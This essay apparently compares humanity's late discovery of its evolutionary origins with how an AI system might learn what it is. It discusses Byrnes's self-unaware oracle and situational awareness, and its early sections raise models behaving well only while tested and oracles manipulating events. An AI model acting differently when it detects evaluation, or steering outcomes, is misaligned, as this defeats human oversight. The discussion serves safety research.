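# Humanity's late discovery of its evolutionary origins as an analogy for AI systems discovering theirs

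## The comparison, and what it means to discover one's own origins

The human species is about 300,000 years old. In 1858, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the theory of natural selection, which explains how the species came about. The theory has been in print for less than a thousandth of human history. Before 1858, people lived among fossils and farm animals and watched their children grow up to look like them, but did not work out how their species came about.

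An AI system's developers may have reasons to keep it from learning about its origin. Suppose they build a restricted system, one deliberately given no information about itself, its makers or AI in general. Would a capable system of this kind stay ignorant of what it is, as people did for so long, or would it work it out, as people eventually did? The comparison has no standard version, so anyone making it must assemble it from the history of biology, the philosophy of first-person belief and a few proposals for AI systems that lack self-knowledge.

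### Natural selection and training

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations, without anyone choosing or planning it. Even a slight advantage is enough, given time. In the simplest case, each offspring copies a single parent. Suppose a variant starts in one individual in a thousand and leaves 1 percent more offspring than its rivals. Its ratio to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so it reaches half the population after ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694, generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 17,000 years, more than three times the length of written history. Over far longer spans, populations that live apart become different species. This leads to the claim of common descent, that different species, including humans, descend from shared ancestors.

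A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically. The training program hides the next word of a text (strictly the next token, a word-sized piece), has the model predict it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample dialogues. They often also ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gives an example with 4 trillion tokens of general text and about 0.6 billion tokens of sample dialogue, or roughly one dialogue token for every 6,700 tokens of general text.

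Developers choose the data and the measure of success when they train a model, whereas nobody did that for human ancestors. But neither evolution nor training leaves a memory of itself. A baby is born with no memory of its ancestors' competition, and a model's weights hold the result of all the adjustments made in training but no log of them. Humans and models both have to learn about their origins from somewhere else, if they learn about them at all.

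### Why anyone would want an AI system ignorant of itself

Researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or used, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A model that recognises a test could behave well only until the test is over, which would be much harder if it didn't know that it was a model or that people test models.

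Steven Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, took the idea much further. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. An oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to steer events to make them easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) describes this worry. Byrnes's remedy was an oracle with no concept of "me". It would build a model of the world by learning to predict hidden parts of a dataset, such as all the data on the internet, from the visible parts. Nothing in that model would be flagged as the system itself, a part of the system or a consequence of what the system does.

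To find a cure for cancer, the operators of such an oracle would request the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The output might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, and the operators would then combine X and Y themselves. Byrnes thought that a system could not deceive, manipulate or try to preserve itself if it did not know that it was a computation running somewhere in the universe. The post was labeled preliminary brainstorming, and Byrnes later revised much of it.

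This oracle could know a great deal about AI without ever concluding that the oracle it reads about is itself. In Byrnes's example, it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and learns from news stories that an AI project is using one there. Once newspapers report the cancer cure, it starts to predict what the Mexican oracle will do next, and perhaps reads that oracle's source code. If asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might answer that the scientists in Mexico will get one from their oracle.

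A restricted system, by contrast, would be ignorant because its developers had kept the facts out of its data. One commenter under the post doubted that anybody can do this thoroughly. The commenter had worked for a company that stripped personal details from advertising data and met the European legal standard. Its staff later found that they could still narrow any customer down to about three people on average. Byrnes agreed that cleaning data this way is very hard, and preferred to leave the facts in and cut the link between them and any "me".

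### Two lessons from one history

Human history supports two opposite expectations about an AI system denied information about its origins. The first is that a capable reasoner can stay ignorant of its origins for a very long time. Aristotle and Newton had writing, colleagues and an interest in hard questions, and neither discovered natural selection. If they could miss it, intelligence alone is not enough to find the answer, and a developer might hope that the AI system would stay ignorant too.

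The opposite lesson is that a developer who doesn't tell an AI system about its origins only delays the discovery, though it's unclear for how long. People discovered their own origins without being told. Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection by observing ordinary plants and animals.

Neither lesson has a recognised author in this form, and Byrnes drew neither. A commenter on the post came closest, remarking that one of Byrnes's example systems, a predictor built like the human neocortex, sounded like a description of humans, who are self-aware. Another commenter brought in evolution, but to argue that an optimising process with no awareness of itself can still act much as if it were looking after its own survival, since evolution produces more and more material for evolution to work on. If so, a system without self-knowledge could still be dangerous.

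The lessons are consistent as history, but they conflict over which part of the record applies to machines. That conflict is hard to judge while "finding out" can mean so many things.

### Five discoveries

A reasoner who asks about its origins has at least five things to learn, and can learn some of them without the others.

| What there is to discover | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
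| That one's kind had a beginning | There was a time without humans | There was a time without such systems |
| What it came from | Earlier apes, and other animals before them | A network that engineers built, and data that people produced |
| By what process | Natural selection | Training |
| What the process favoured | Traits that led to more surviving descendants | Accurate prediction, then answers that graders preferred |
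| That all this is true of oneself | "I am one of those animals" | "I am one of those models" |

The beginning is the easiest of these to discover. Many religions correctly teach that humanity had one, whatever one thinks of the rest of their accounts. Aristotle thought animal species were eternal, though he knew far more biology than most people who told creation stories. An AI system might infer that it had a beginning by noticing that all its texts stop at a certain date, but it would learn very little from this about what happened then.

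One can also discover what one came from without discovering the process. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued in 1809 that species turn into other species, half a century before anyone published natural selection as the main cause. An AI system might likewise infer from the character of its knowledge that it somehow came from human writing, without having any idea that it has weights or that they were adjusted.

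It is possible to understand a selection process without knowing what it favoured. In the 1960s, biologists who fully accepted natural selection were still arguing over whether it promotes the good of the group or that of the individual and its genes. Similarly, a model could understand how training from human preferences works without knowing whether its own graders preferred long answers to short ones, or confident answers to hedged ones. A developer who worries about tests has particular reason to care whether a model knows this, because a system trying to please its graders would need that knowledge.

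### Knowing that it is true of oneself

The last row of the table concerns first-person knowledge, which is knowing that a description applies to oneself rather than only that something fits it. John Perry introduced the difference in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) with a story about following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out, everyone else in the shop could have believed that John Perry was making a mess, and none of them would have rearranged their own carts.

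David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave a precise account of this gap. For Lewis, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and to believe it is to place oneself in one of those worlds. He describes two gods who live in the same world and know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and more propositions cannot help because they already know them all. Each would have to ascribe to himself a property that only one of them has, such as living on the tallest mountain. Byrnes's oracle, if it worked as described, would be in much the same position with respect to the supercomputer in Mexico.

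Byrnes gave a similar reason for thinking that a self-unaware oracle would work. Just as David Hume had argued that no "ought" follows from an "is", Byrnes held that no first-person perspective follows from any amount of third-person information. A commenter replied that a system trying to predict the world often does better if it models itself as something that affects the world. Good predictors would therefore tend to do so, and two of Byrnes's three example systems, the brain-like predictor and a future descendant of the language model GPT-2, could well turn out self-aware. The commenter granted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from the dangers of agency, but nobody knew how to build one, or how to tell in advance whether they had.

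Byrnes conceded problems with two examples. The post had listed any fixed computation from inputs to outputs as self-unaware, but the commenter pointed out that an ordinary goal-seeking AI agent can also be a fixed computation. The other example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that searches all computable hypotheses for those that best predict the data, favouring simple ones. Byrnes first wrote that such a search would never produce the statement that it was a computer running Solomonoff induction. In the correction, Byrnes conceded that the search ends in a predictive algorithm, and that it is "not so obvious" whether this algorithm is self-unaware.

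Within weeks, Byrnes's next post on the subject went further. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) calls the self-unaware design unnecessary and perhaps harmful to the quality of the world-model, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes decided that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term and that the Hume-like barrier is imperfect. As evidence, Byrnes pointed to people who take seriously the idea that the universe is a computer simulation, a few of whom may act to influence whoever is running it. If they are right about the simulation, they worked it out from inside it without help. Byrnes still suspected that a pure predictor would find the leap harder, because nothing in its training rewards a first step in that direction.

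A short post on the Alignment Forum, *Predictions & Self-awareness*, uses the mirror test to defend the barrier. Many animals see an animal in the mirror, but only some recognise themselves. According to the post, those that do are matching the moving shape to an innate, evolved sense of self. A predictor that finds a description of itself in its data has no such sense, so it has nothing to match the description to.

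Lewis's paper helps to clarify this dispute. It borrows another of Perry's characters, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. Reading alone will never tell Lingens who he is, but he can also see the shelves around him. If the books convince him that exactly one person is in a position to see just that, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he can combine this with his first-person belief about what he sees and work out who and where he is. So Byrnes was right that third-person facts do not suffice by themselves, but this protects a developer only if the system has nothing that could play the same role as Lingens's view of the shelves. A system that can register "this is the text in front of me" may already have enough first-person information to work out what it is.

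Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that first-person belief matters this much, and explain the differences in behaviour by ability. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire, and Mike and a friend both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and want Mike to roll on the ground. Only Mike rolls, because only Mike can directly make Mike roll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses their objection and questions whether this explanation covers all human action. If it does, a system's ignorance of itself provides less safety than Byrnes hoped. A commenter under the 2019 post made nearly the same point, arguing that a system that picks its outputs for their predicted consequences is an agent, whether or not its memory contains the sentence "I am running on this specific computer".

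Today's chatbots are a hard case because they can state what they are without necessarily having discovered it. A chatbot asked what it is will usually answer that it is an AI, often because people trained it to say so. Šekrst followed such self-descriptions through the training of small open models and found that fine-tuning on sample dialogues makes models speak as an AI by default. When asked to write its own diary, one tuned model described an ordinary human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced an AI-like entry 12 times out of 25. Models can also be mistaken about their identity. *STEMMA* (2026) records models that named the wrong company as their maker, and in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models falsely told that they were Claude typically came to favour Claude.

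Drawing on Perry and Lewis, Šekrst argues that a report is evidence about the speaker's inner states only if its "I" refers to the speaker and the reported state helped cause the report. A parrot that has learned to say "I am a parrot" is correct but has not discovered anything. Larger models do not clearly avoid this problem. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact questions from a behavioural test and asked them to predict their own behaviour. These predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.24, while predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.28. This is evidence against the models having privileged access to their own habits. It is compatible with a more modest kind of self-knowledge, in which a model classifies itself as an AI system and applies what it has learned about such systems.

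Perry's sack suggests a better test than asking a system about itself, which is to see whether its self-description changes what it does. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system instruction, so that only the source label differed. In 13 of 25 models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from the others, and seven of these 13 models could also say that the message was theirs. The researchers then had models play a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written an earlier message, without asking them who wrote it. When the researchers edited the internal marker for the model's own messages, the role that models took in the game shifted as predicted. The marker therefore affects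 behavior, somewhat as Perry's belief did. It showed no relation to scores on graduate-level science questions, which counts against the view that self-reference arrives with general ability. But the marker follows the label regardless of who actually wrote the text, and a model that identifies a message as its own may still not recognize that it is a language model. The result also does not cover the bare predictor that Byrnes had in mind, because every model in the study came with a conversation format.

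The human counterpart of the chatbot is a cattle breeder in, say, 1750. The breeder chooses the bulls, knows that calves take after their parents, and can see that the herd has changed since the previous generation managed it. The breeder understands selection far better than most philosophers of the time, but never considers that a similar process produced people. On Perry's distinction, the breeder lacks knowledge about humans as a kind, rather than failing to apply a known process to themselves. The breeder doesn't know that selection happens without a breeder, or that it produced humans and every other living thing. Because the breeder already knows they are human, learning those facts would immediately lead them to conclude that selection produced them too.

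A chatbot trained on ordinary text has plenty of facts about AI systems but may not know that it is one. A restricted system would lack both the facts and the knowledge that they apply to it. Human history provides 300,000 years of evidence on how long reasoners can take to learn where their kind came from, but little on how long they might take to learn which kind they belong to, because people always knew that they were people.

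## How and when humans found out that they evolved

Humans learned about their origins in a haphazard order. Several people described natural selection without realizing that it could produce new species, and many readers had heard that humans descend from other animals before anyone could convincingly explain how.

### Greek and Roman accounts of survival

Empedocles, a Greek philosopher and poet of the fifth century BC, thought that animals had a beginning and that most of the first ones had died out. Sedley (2003), in *Lucretius and the New Empedocles*, reconstructs the story from fragments and later reports. In it, single body parts sprang up first and wandered about, including arms without shoulders and eyes without faces. The parts then joined into creatures such as oxen with human faces. Most of these could not live, but a few survived and eventually reproduced. Many scholars believe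 that Empedocles was describing a different phase of the universe, but Sedley argues that the story is about the animals alive today.

Sedley calls this natural selection, but the term fits only in part. The creatures had to pass one test, whether their parts worked together, and those that passed bred their own kind. Small inherited differences never add up over generations in the story, so no species turns into another. The parts didn't arise by chance either, since in one fragment the goddess Aphrodite makes the eye much as a craftsman makes a lantern.

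A century later, in the *Physics*, Aristotle stated the idea more clearly than Empedocles had, but rejected it. He compared the growth of teeth to rain, which falls because rising vapour cools, not in order to make the corn grow. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad without any purpose, he suggested, and animals whose parts happened to suit them survived while the rest perished. He answered that teeth come up the same way always or nearly always, whereas chance events are irregular. Since he held that everything happens either by coincidence or for a purpose, he concluded that teeth must grow for a purpose.

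Natural selection falls between these two options. Variations arise without regard to their use, but the animals that survive pass theirs on, which makes the result regular. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle argued against Empedocles that humans come from humans, and that the characteristics of the parent determine those of the young. Adding inheritance to Empedocles' story would have answered Aristotle's own objection about regularity. Darwin later misread the *Physics*. A note he added to the *Origin of Species* in 1866 quotes the passage about teeth as if it were Aristotle's own view.

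In *De Rerum Natura*, written in the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius described a young Earth that produced many defective creatures, some without feet or mouths, which died or failed to breed. Courage preserved the lions, cunning the foxes and speed the stags, while dogs, sheep and cattle survived because people found them useful. As Sedley points out, Lucretius had well-made and badly made members of the same kind meeting different fates, which is much closer to natural selection than Empedocles' monsters. But in the poem, selection only eliminates kinds and does not create new ones. Lucretius held that every kind keeps its own character by a fixed law of nature, and he argued that centaurs are impossible partly because a horse is in its prime at three, when a boy is barely weaned.

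Popular histories often begin earlier, with Anaximander in the sixth century BC. Carter, Peterson and Jordan write in *The Evolution of Early Evolutionary Theory* that he derived humans from fish. But according to ancient reports, he thought the first humans grew up inside fish-like creatures until they could look after themselves. This explains how the first babies survived without parents, and does not involve fish changing into people over generations. Wilkins (2016) warns that one can find precursors for nearly any idea. His example is Henry Fairfield Osborn, a palaeontologist who wanted to make Darwin look less original and who, in the 1890s, found natural selection among the early Greeks.

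### Kinship, time and change

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus grouped humans with apes without concluding that the two were related. According to the Linnean Society's *Linnaeus and Race*, his 1735 classification placed humans, apes and sloths in one order, which he later renamed Primates. A Dutch colleague objected within the year. The 1735 edition gives humans and apes separate genera, although National Geographic's *If We Evolved From Monkeys…* says Linnaeus originally put humans and chimpanzees in the same one. In 1747, he challenged the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, and the rest of the world, to name a difference between humans and apes that justified separate genera. He added that if he called humans apes, he would have all the theologians against him. Linnaeus had some of the best evidence for what humans came from, but for most of his life he believed that there were as many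 species as God had made in the beginning, and he took the evidence as a fact about the order of creation.

Others were discovering that the Earth was old and that different animals had once lived on it. In the seventeenth century, Archbishop James Ussher had dated the creation to 4004 BC by adding up biblical generations. The Scottish geologist James Hutton argued in 1788 that land continually wears away into the sea and rises again, and that the rocks show no trace of a beginning. Between 1796 and 1812, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier showed that many fossil bones belonged to extinct species. Older rocks contained animal fossils but no human remains, so geologists now had evidence from outside scripture of a time without humans. Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830, explained the landscape by slow processes that are still at work. Darwin took the first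 volume aboard HMS *Beagle* in 1831.

Natural selection needs this deep time. In humans, a variant with a 1 percent advantage needs 17,000 years to become common, and Ussher allowed only 6,000. But a long past does not by itself suggest evolution, and Lyell argued against it in his second volume.

Hutton is the most striking case because he also described natural selection. In 2003 the geologist Paul Pearson drew attention to a chapter Hutton had published in 1794, which the Wallace Fund, an organization that commemorates Alfred Russel Wallace, quotes at length. Hutton wrote that if dogs live by speed and sharp sight, the slowest are the most likely to perish and the fastest survive to reproduce. If they depended more on scent, the same principle would turn them into good scent hounds. A reader's letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, which also draws on Pearson, notes that Hutton applied this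 only to varieties and thought that God had ordained the species. So by 1794 Hutton had concluded that the Earth was immensely old and had clearly described selection, but he had not discovered where species come from.

Some naturalists did accept that species change. Rieppel, in *The History of Evolutionary Thought*, describes how Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis traced extra fingers and toes through a friend's family tree. Maupertuis concluded in 1751 that embryos can form with mistakes, and that heritable mistakes could transform a species. In 1809, Lamarck proposed that life tends to become more complex, and that animals in new surroundings acquire new habits, which enlarge the organs they use and shrink the ones they don't. He thought their young then inherit these changes. He also sketched how a tree-living ape might become human by giving up climbing and starting to walk upright. Lamarck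 was thus roughly right about what humans came from but wrong about the process. His theory also lacked full common descent, since he thought that simple life kept arising afresh and starting new lines.

By the 1840s, human descent from other animals was a popular subject. Robert Chambers, a Scottish publisher, argued for it anonymously in *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* (1844). *Invention of a Historical Puzzle* (Kamözüt, 2021) reports that the book sold over 15,000 copies by 1850 and that Prince Albert read it aloud to Queen Victoria. Scientists were much less impressed. The geologist Adam Sedgwick attacked it in an 85-page review, mostly for bad reasoning and lack of evidence. Chambers had relied on phrenology, the supposed reading of character from skull shape, and had no good explanation for how one species becomes another.

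### Selection before Darwin

William Charles Wells, a physician in London, applied selection to human beings in an 1813 paper to the Royal Society about a white woman with patches of dark skin. The paper was printed in 1818, and Darwin Online reproduces the passage as Darwin later quoted it. Wells observed that all animals vary and that farmers improve their stock by selecting from it. He proposed that nature does the same with people, but more slowly. Some of the first inhabitants of central Africa, he reasoned, would have withstood the local diseases better than others, and they would have multiplied while their neighbours dwindled. He assumed that the survivors were dark. Wells was explaining differences between human populations, and did not ask whether the same process had produced humans.

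Another physician, Joseph Adams, made a similar suggestion in 1814, but he may have taken the idea from Wells. Adams credited a paper by a "Dr. Wright" in the Royal Society's journal. Histories of Ecology's *Anticipating natural selection* (2014) could find no such paper and proposes that Adams meant Wells. He could have confused Wells's name with that of William Wright, who had written on smallpox, Adams's own subject.

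Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, published the fullest early version of natural selection in 1831, in a book about growing timber for warships. He claimed priority in the *Gardeners' Chronicle* in April 1860, a few months after the *Origin* came out. Darwin ordered the book and, in a letter, called it "a complete but not developed anticipation" (The Victorian Web). In the third edition of the *Origin*, he credited Matthew with "precisely the same view" as himself and Wallace (*Patrick Matthew*, Why Evolution Is True, 2022). When an American reader pointed out Wells's paper in 1865, Darwin joked in a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker that "poor old Patrick Matthew" would have to stop calling himself the discoverer on his title pages (Histories of Ecology, 2016).

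Darwin may have given Matthew too much credit. Another article on The Victorian Web denies that Matthew had a theory of evolution, because he wrote in a letter that a constructive power creates and selection only chooses among its creations. This goes too far, since Matthew wrote in his 1831 book that descendants of the same parents might become distinct species under very different conditions. But he gave the idea only a few scattered pages and then did not return to it for almost thirty years.

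The criminologist Mike Sutton argued in 2014 that Darwin and Wallace took the idea of natural selection from Matthew. The Wallace Fund replies that no document supports this, and that one of the three supposed go-betweens never reviewed Matthew's book, though Sutton says he did. It adds that one could build an equally good case that Matthew took the idea from Hutton, since in 1808 he attended the Edinburgh lectures of Thomas Hope, one of Hutton's strongest supporters. No direct evidence supports either accusation.

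Futility Closet's *Early Observer* (2025) quotes the historian Peter Bowler, who thinks that a contributor to science must develop an idea and persuade others of it, not just have it first. That is a reasonable rule for giving credit, but it is less useful for judging what a single reasoner can work out. For that purpose, Hutton, Wells and Matthew all count, at least in part.

### Darwin and Wallace

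Darwin came home from the *Beagle* voyage in 1836. In his autobiography, he writes that once he became convinced, in 1837 or 1838, that species change, he could not avoid believing that humans came under the same law. He therefore accepted that he was descended from other animals before he knew what caused species to change.

In the autumn of 1838 Darwin read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, first published in 1798. Malthus argued that populations grow faster than their food supply. By his figures, an unchecked human population doubles every 25 years, so it would grow about a millionfold in 500 years. Since no population does this for long, many individuals must die early or leave no young. Darwin saw that under these conditions favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones would not.

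The usual story is that Darwin then waited twenty years to publish a finished theory. Kamözüt disputes this, arguing that the theory was not ready until Darwin could explain why the descendants of one species diverge and form many species. Darwin's answer, the principle of divergence, is that the more the descendants differ, the more ways of living are open to them. He probably arrived at this principle in the summer of 1857, in which case he hardly delayed at all. But Darwin wrote a long essay on natural selection in 1844 and asked his wife to have it published if he died, so he evidently thought by then that he had something worth printing, even if it wasn't complete.

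Wallace was collecting animals in the Malay Archipelago when he reached the same idea in early 1858. While ill with fever, he remembered Malthus, whom he had read years before. He wrote an essay and posted it to Darwin. Lyell and Hooker had it read to the Linnean Society in London on 1 July, together with extracts from Darwin's unpublished work. Darwin finished the *Origin* the following year.

In the *Origin*, Darwin included only one short passage on human ancestry, promising that "light will be thrown on the origin of man and his history". Some historians think he was being timid. Kamözüt points out that Darwin also predicted a new foundation for psychology in that passage, with every mental power acquired by degrees, and that he didn't trace the ancestry of any other particular species in the book either. Darwin discussed human evolution fully in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he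 argued that humans descend from an Old World monkey and that their ancestors probably lived in Africa. Wallace, who had also discovered natural selection, maintained from 1869 that it could not have produced the human mind.

### Doubts after 1859

Physics soon seemed to rule the theory out. In 1862, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it began as molten rock at a uniform temperature T and had since lost heat by conduction through solid rock. Under these assumptions, the temperature gradient near the surface, G, falls with time t according to G = T/√(πκt), where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, so t = T²/(πκG²). With a starting temperature of 7,000°F, a gradient of 1°F for every 50 feet of depth and a κ of 400 square feet a year, the answer is just under 100 million years.

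Kelvin first put the Earth's age at between 20 and 400 million years, but by 1897 he preferred 20 to 40 million. Darwin had estimated that a single English valley took 300 million years to erode, but he dropped the figure from later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. Kelvin's arithmetic was right, but he wrongly assumed that heat moved through the whole Earth as it does through solid rock. One of his former assistants showed in 1895 that if heat moves more easily in the deep interior, the same measurements allow an age of billions of years. Geologists later used radioactivity to date rocks directly, and by the 1950s they had put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years.

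Most naturalists accepted common descent within about fifteen years of the *Origin*, but many did not accept that natural selection was its main cause. In the decades around 1900, some biologists returned to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics, others believed in built-in trends that carried a lineage in one direction, and others thought new species appeared in sudden jumps. For about half a century, educated people could know what humans came from while experts disagreed about how it had happened.

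One difficulty was that Darwin and most of his contemporaries thought offspring blend the characteristics of their parents. If each child is the average of two unrelated parents, the variance of a trait, which measures how widely individuals differ, halves in every generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth of it remains, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on.

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, had published the solution in 1866. When he crossed purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had purple flowers, but about a quarter of the next generation had white ones. Whatever made the flowers white had passed through a purple generation intact. Few people took notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results and recognised that Mendel had found them first. Even then, many early geneticists thought that Mendel's work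 counted against Darwin, because the differences he studied were large and abrupt.

Three people did most of the mathematics that reconciled Mendel's genetics with Darwin's theory of natural selection. Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that many genes with small effects produce the smooth variation Darwin had described, and he published a general theory of selection in 1930. Starting in 1924, J. B. S. Haldane calculated how quickly selection changes the frequency of a gene. He worked out that dark peppered moths, which had replaced pale ones around Manchester in about fifty years, must have left about 50% more offspring than the pale ones. In 1931, Sewall Wright added the effects of chance in small populations. By the 1940s, most biologists agreed that natural selection was the main cause of adaptation.

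### How long the wait was

| Clock starts with | Date | Years until 1858 |
|---|---|---|
| The first *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | about 300,000 |
| The first writing | about 3200 BC | about 5,050 |
| Aristotle's study of animals | about 345 BC | about 2,200 |
| Hutton's theory of the Earth | 1788 | 70 |
| Malthus's essay on population | 1798 | 60 |

The longest of these waits is 5,000 times the shortest. The first one includes many generations who had no writing and could not build on one another's observations for long. Starting with Aristotle makes sense for measuring how long biology took, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Biology* (2006) describes him as the originator of the scientific study of life. But people did not work on the problem steadily for 2,200 years. Another article in the same encyclopedia notes that Lucretius's poem returned to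 circulation only in the fifteenth century, and that the idea of rigidly fixed species became firmly established only in the early modern period.

Malthus's essay made the discovery of natural selection easier for Darwin and Wallace, who both credited him, but others managed at least part of it without him. Hutton, for example, described selection four years before the essay appeared. Starting the history with Malthus relies on hindsight, because his essay looks like the last ingredient only in light of what Darwin and Wallace later did with it.

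The year 1858 is also only one of several possible dates for the discovery. Choosing Hutton's chapter of 1794 instead would shorten the delay after Aristotle by just 64 years, but would leave no delay after Malthus, who published later. If the discovery had to convince most biologists, the delay after Malthus was about 140 years instead of 60. If it was enough to conclude that humans descend from other animals, by whatever process, Lamarck had done so 21 years after Hutton published his theory of the Earth.

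## Why the discovery took so long

In *Accidents of life*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (2009) was mystified that nobody discovered natural selection until the nineteenth century. To him, any one of Newton's achievements in optics, gravity, motion or calculus looks harder than Darwin's, yet Newton made them nearly two centuries earlier. Euclid's proofs are more than two thousand years old. Dawkins compares natural selection to a sieve that works repeatedly for billions of years. Nobody needs mathematics to follow this, yet it eluded Aristotle and the thinkers who came after him.

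The facts behind natural selection look just as simple. In *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman (2006) lists three from which Darwin inferred it: organisms often have more young than their surroundings can support, the young are never exact copies of their parents, and some of these differences can be inherited. An ancient Greek farmer could have confirmed all three by keeping goats for a few years.

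Historians, biologists and psychologists have proposed at least seven obstacles. All of them could have contributed, so the question is how much of the delay each explains.

### Missing observations

Aristotle described about 500 kinds of animals, mostly from around the eastern Mediterranean. Linnaeus listed about 4,400 in 1758, and by the 1830s ships were bringing home specimens from every ocean. These collections contained patterns that nobody could have seen from Athens. The mockingbirds of the Galápagos differed from island to island, but all resembled mockingbirds in South America. The extinct giants that Darwin dug up in Argentina looked like enlarged armadillos and sloths, which still live on that continent. In 1855 Wallace proposed a general law that each new species appears close in place and time to a similar existing one. Common descent would produce this clustering, whereas a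 creator could have put any animal anywhere.

Fossils and deep time similarly helped by showing that the living world had a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evolution to 1872* treats the nineteenth-century theories of species change as the result of a long development in ideas about life, classification and time. On this view, Aristotle lacked several sciences as well as the necessary insight.

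But the new observations are mostly evidence that species came from other species, and they reveal little about how. Hutton, Wells and Matthew described selection using dogs, farm animals, human diseases and trees, which they could study without a voyage round the world. Some people had the new observations and still rejected common descent. Cuvier, who knew more about extinct animals than anyone else alive, argued against Lamarck's claim that species change. Missing observations can therefore explain why nobody made a good case before about 1800 that humans descend from other animals, but they explain much less well why nobody described the process.

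### A process too slow to watch

Suppose that a variant makes up a share p of a population, and that its bearers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave. Each generation then multiplies the ratio p/(1 − p) by 1 + s. To get from a share p₀ to a share p₁, the variant needs t generations, where

t = ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))] / ln(1 + s).

If the variant goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With an advantage of 1 percent per generation, this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 920 generations, which is about 23,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation. Written history covers only about 200 human generations, in which the variant would go from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

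Nobody would notice this happening. The share changes fastest when it is near one half, and even then it moves only from 50 to 50.25 percent in a generation. To tell such a shift from chance by the usual statistical standard, an observer would have to examine about 320,000 people in each of the two generations.

But selection can also be fast. A variant whose bearers leave twice as many young as the others spreads from 1 to 99 percent of a population in about 13 generations. A dog breeder who raises a new generation every two years would see this in less than thirty years. The Greeks knew about selective breeding. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks a friend who keeps hunting dogs whether he breeds from all of them alike or only from the best, and the friend says only the best.

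The slowness of natural selection made it easy to doubt and kept Darwin and Wallace from seeing it happen, but they inferred it without that direct evidence. Biologists observed it much later. In 1977 a drought killed most of the medium ground finches on a small island in the Galápagos. Peter and Rosemary Grant had already ringed and measured the population, so they could tell that the survivors, and then their young, had larger beaks on average than the birds before the drought.

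### Missing concepts

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr blamed the delay largely on essentialism, the belief that each kind of thing has a fixed inner nature. To an essentialist, fast and slow dogs are imperfect copies of the same thing and the difference between them is noise, so killing the slow dogs would not change the nature of dogs. Mayr's alternative was population thinking, which treats a species as a set of varying individuals and the average dog as only a statistic. On this view, killing the slow dogs changes the species.

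Shtulman similarly distinguishes two types of evolutionary theory. In a variational theory such as Darwin's, individuals differ and some leave more offspring than others. In a transformational theory, the whole species changes together, as if its inner nature were shifting. Lamarck and Chambers had transformational theories, as did Ernst Haeckel in 1876, Edward Cope in 1896 and Leo Berg in 1926. The last three wrote after Darwin had published, so ignorance of the alternative doesn't explain their choice.

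Essentialism about species also seems to be widespread. According to the studies that Shtulman reviews, children as young as four believe that members of a species share hidden properties, and such beliefs also appear among the Yukatek Maya and in Brazil, as well as in the United States. The anthropologist Scott Atran compared forest-dwelling Maya with Americans living in cities, and argues that people everywhere believe that each species has an underlying nature that causes its visible traits. Shtulman and Laura Schulz have suggested a practical reason for this, which is that someone who eats deer and avoids tigers needs to know an animal's species but has little use for knowing how it differs from others of its kind.

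The claim that essentialism held biologists back for two thousand years is much less certain. The historian Mary Winsor argues that Mayr and his allies largely made up this part of the story, and that naturalists before Darwin often accepted exceptions. Darwin's older contemporary William Whewell wrote that a natural group is held together by a typical example, around which the other members cluster, and not by a definition. Essentialism also didn't stop Hutton from thinking about individual dogs.

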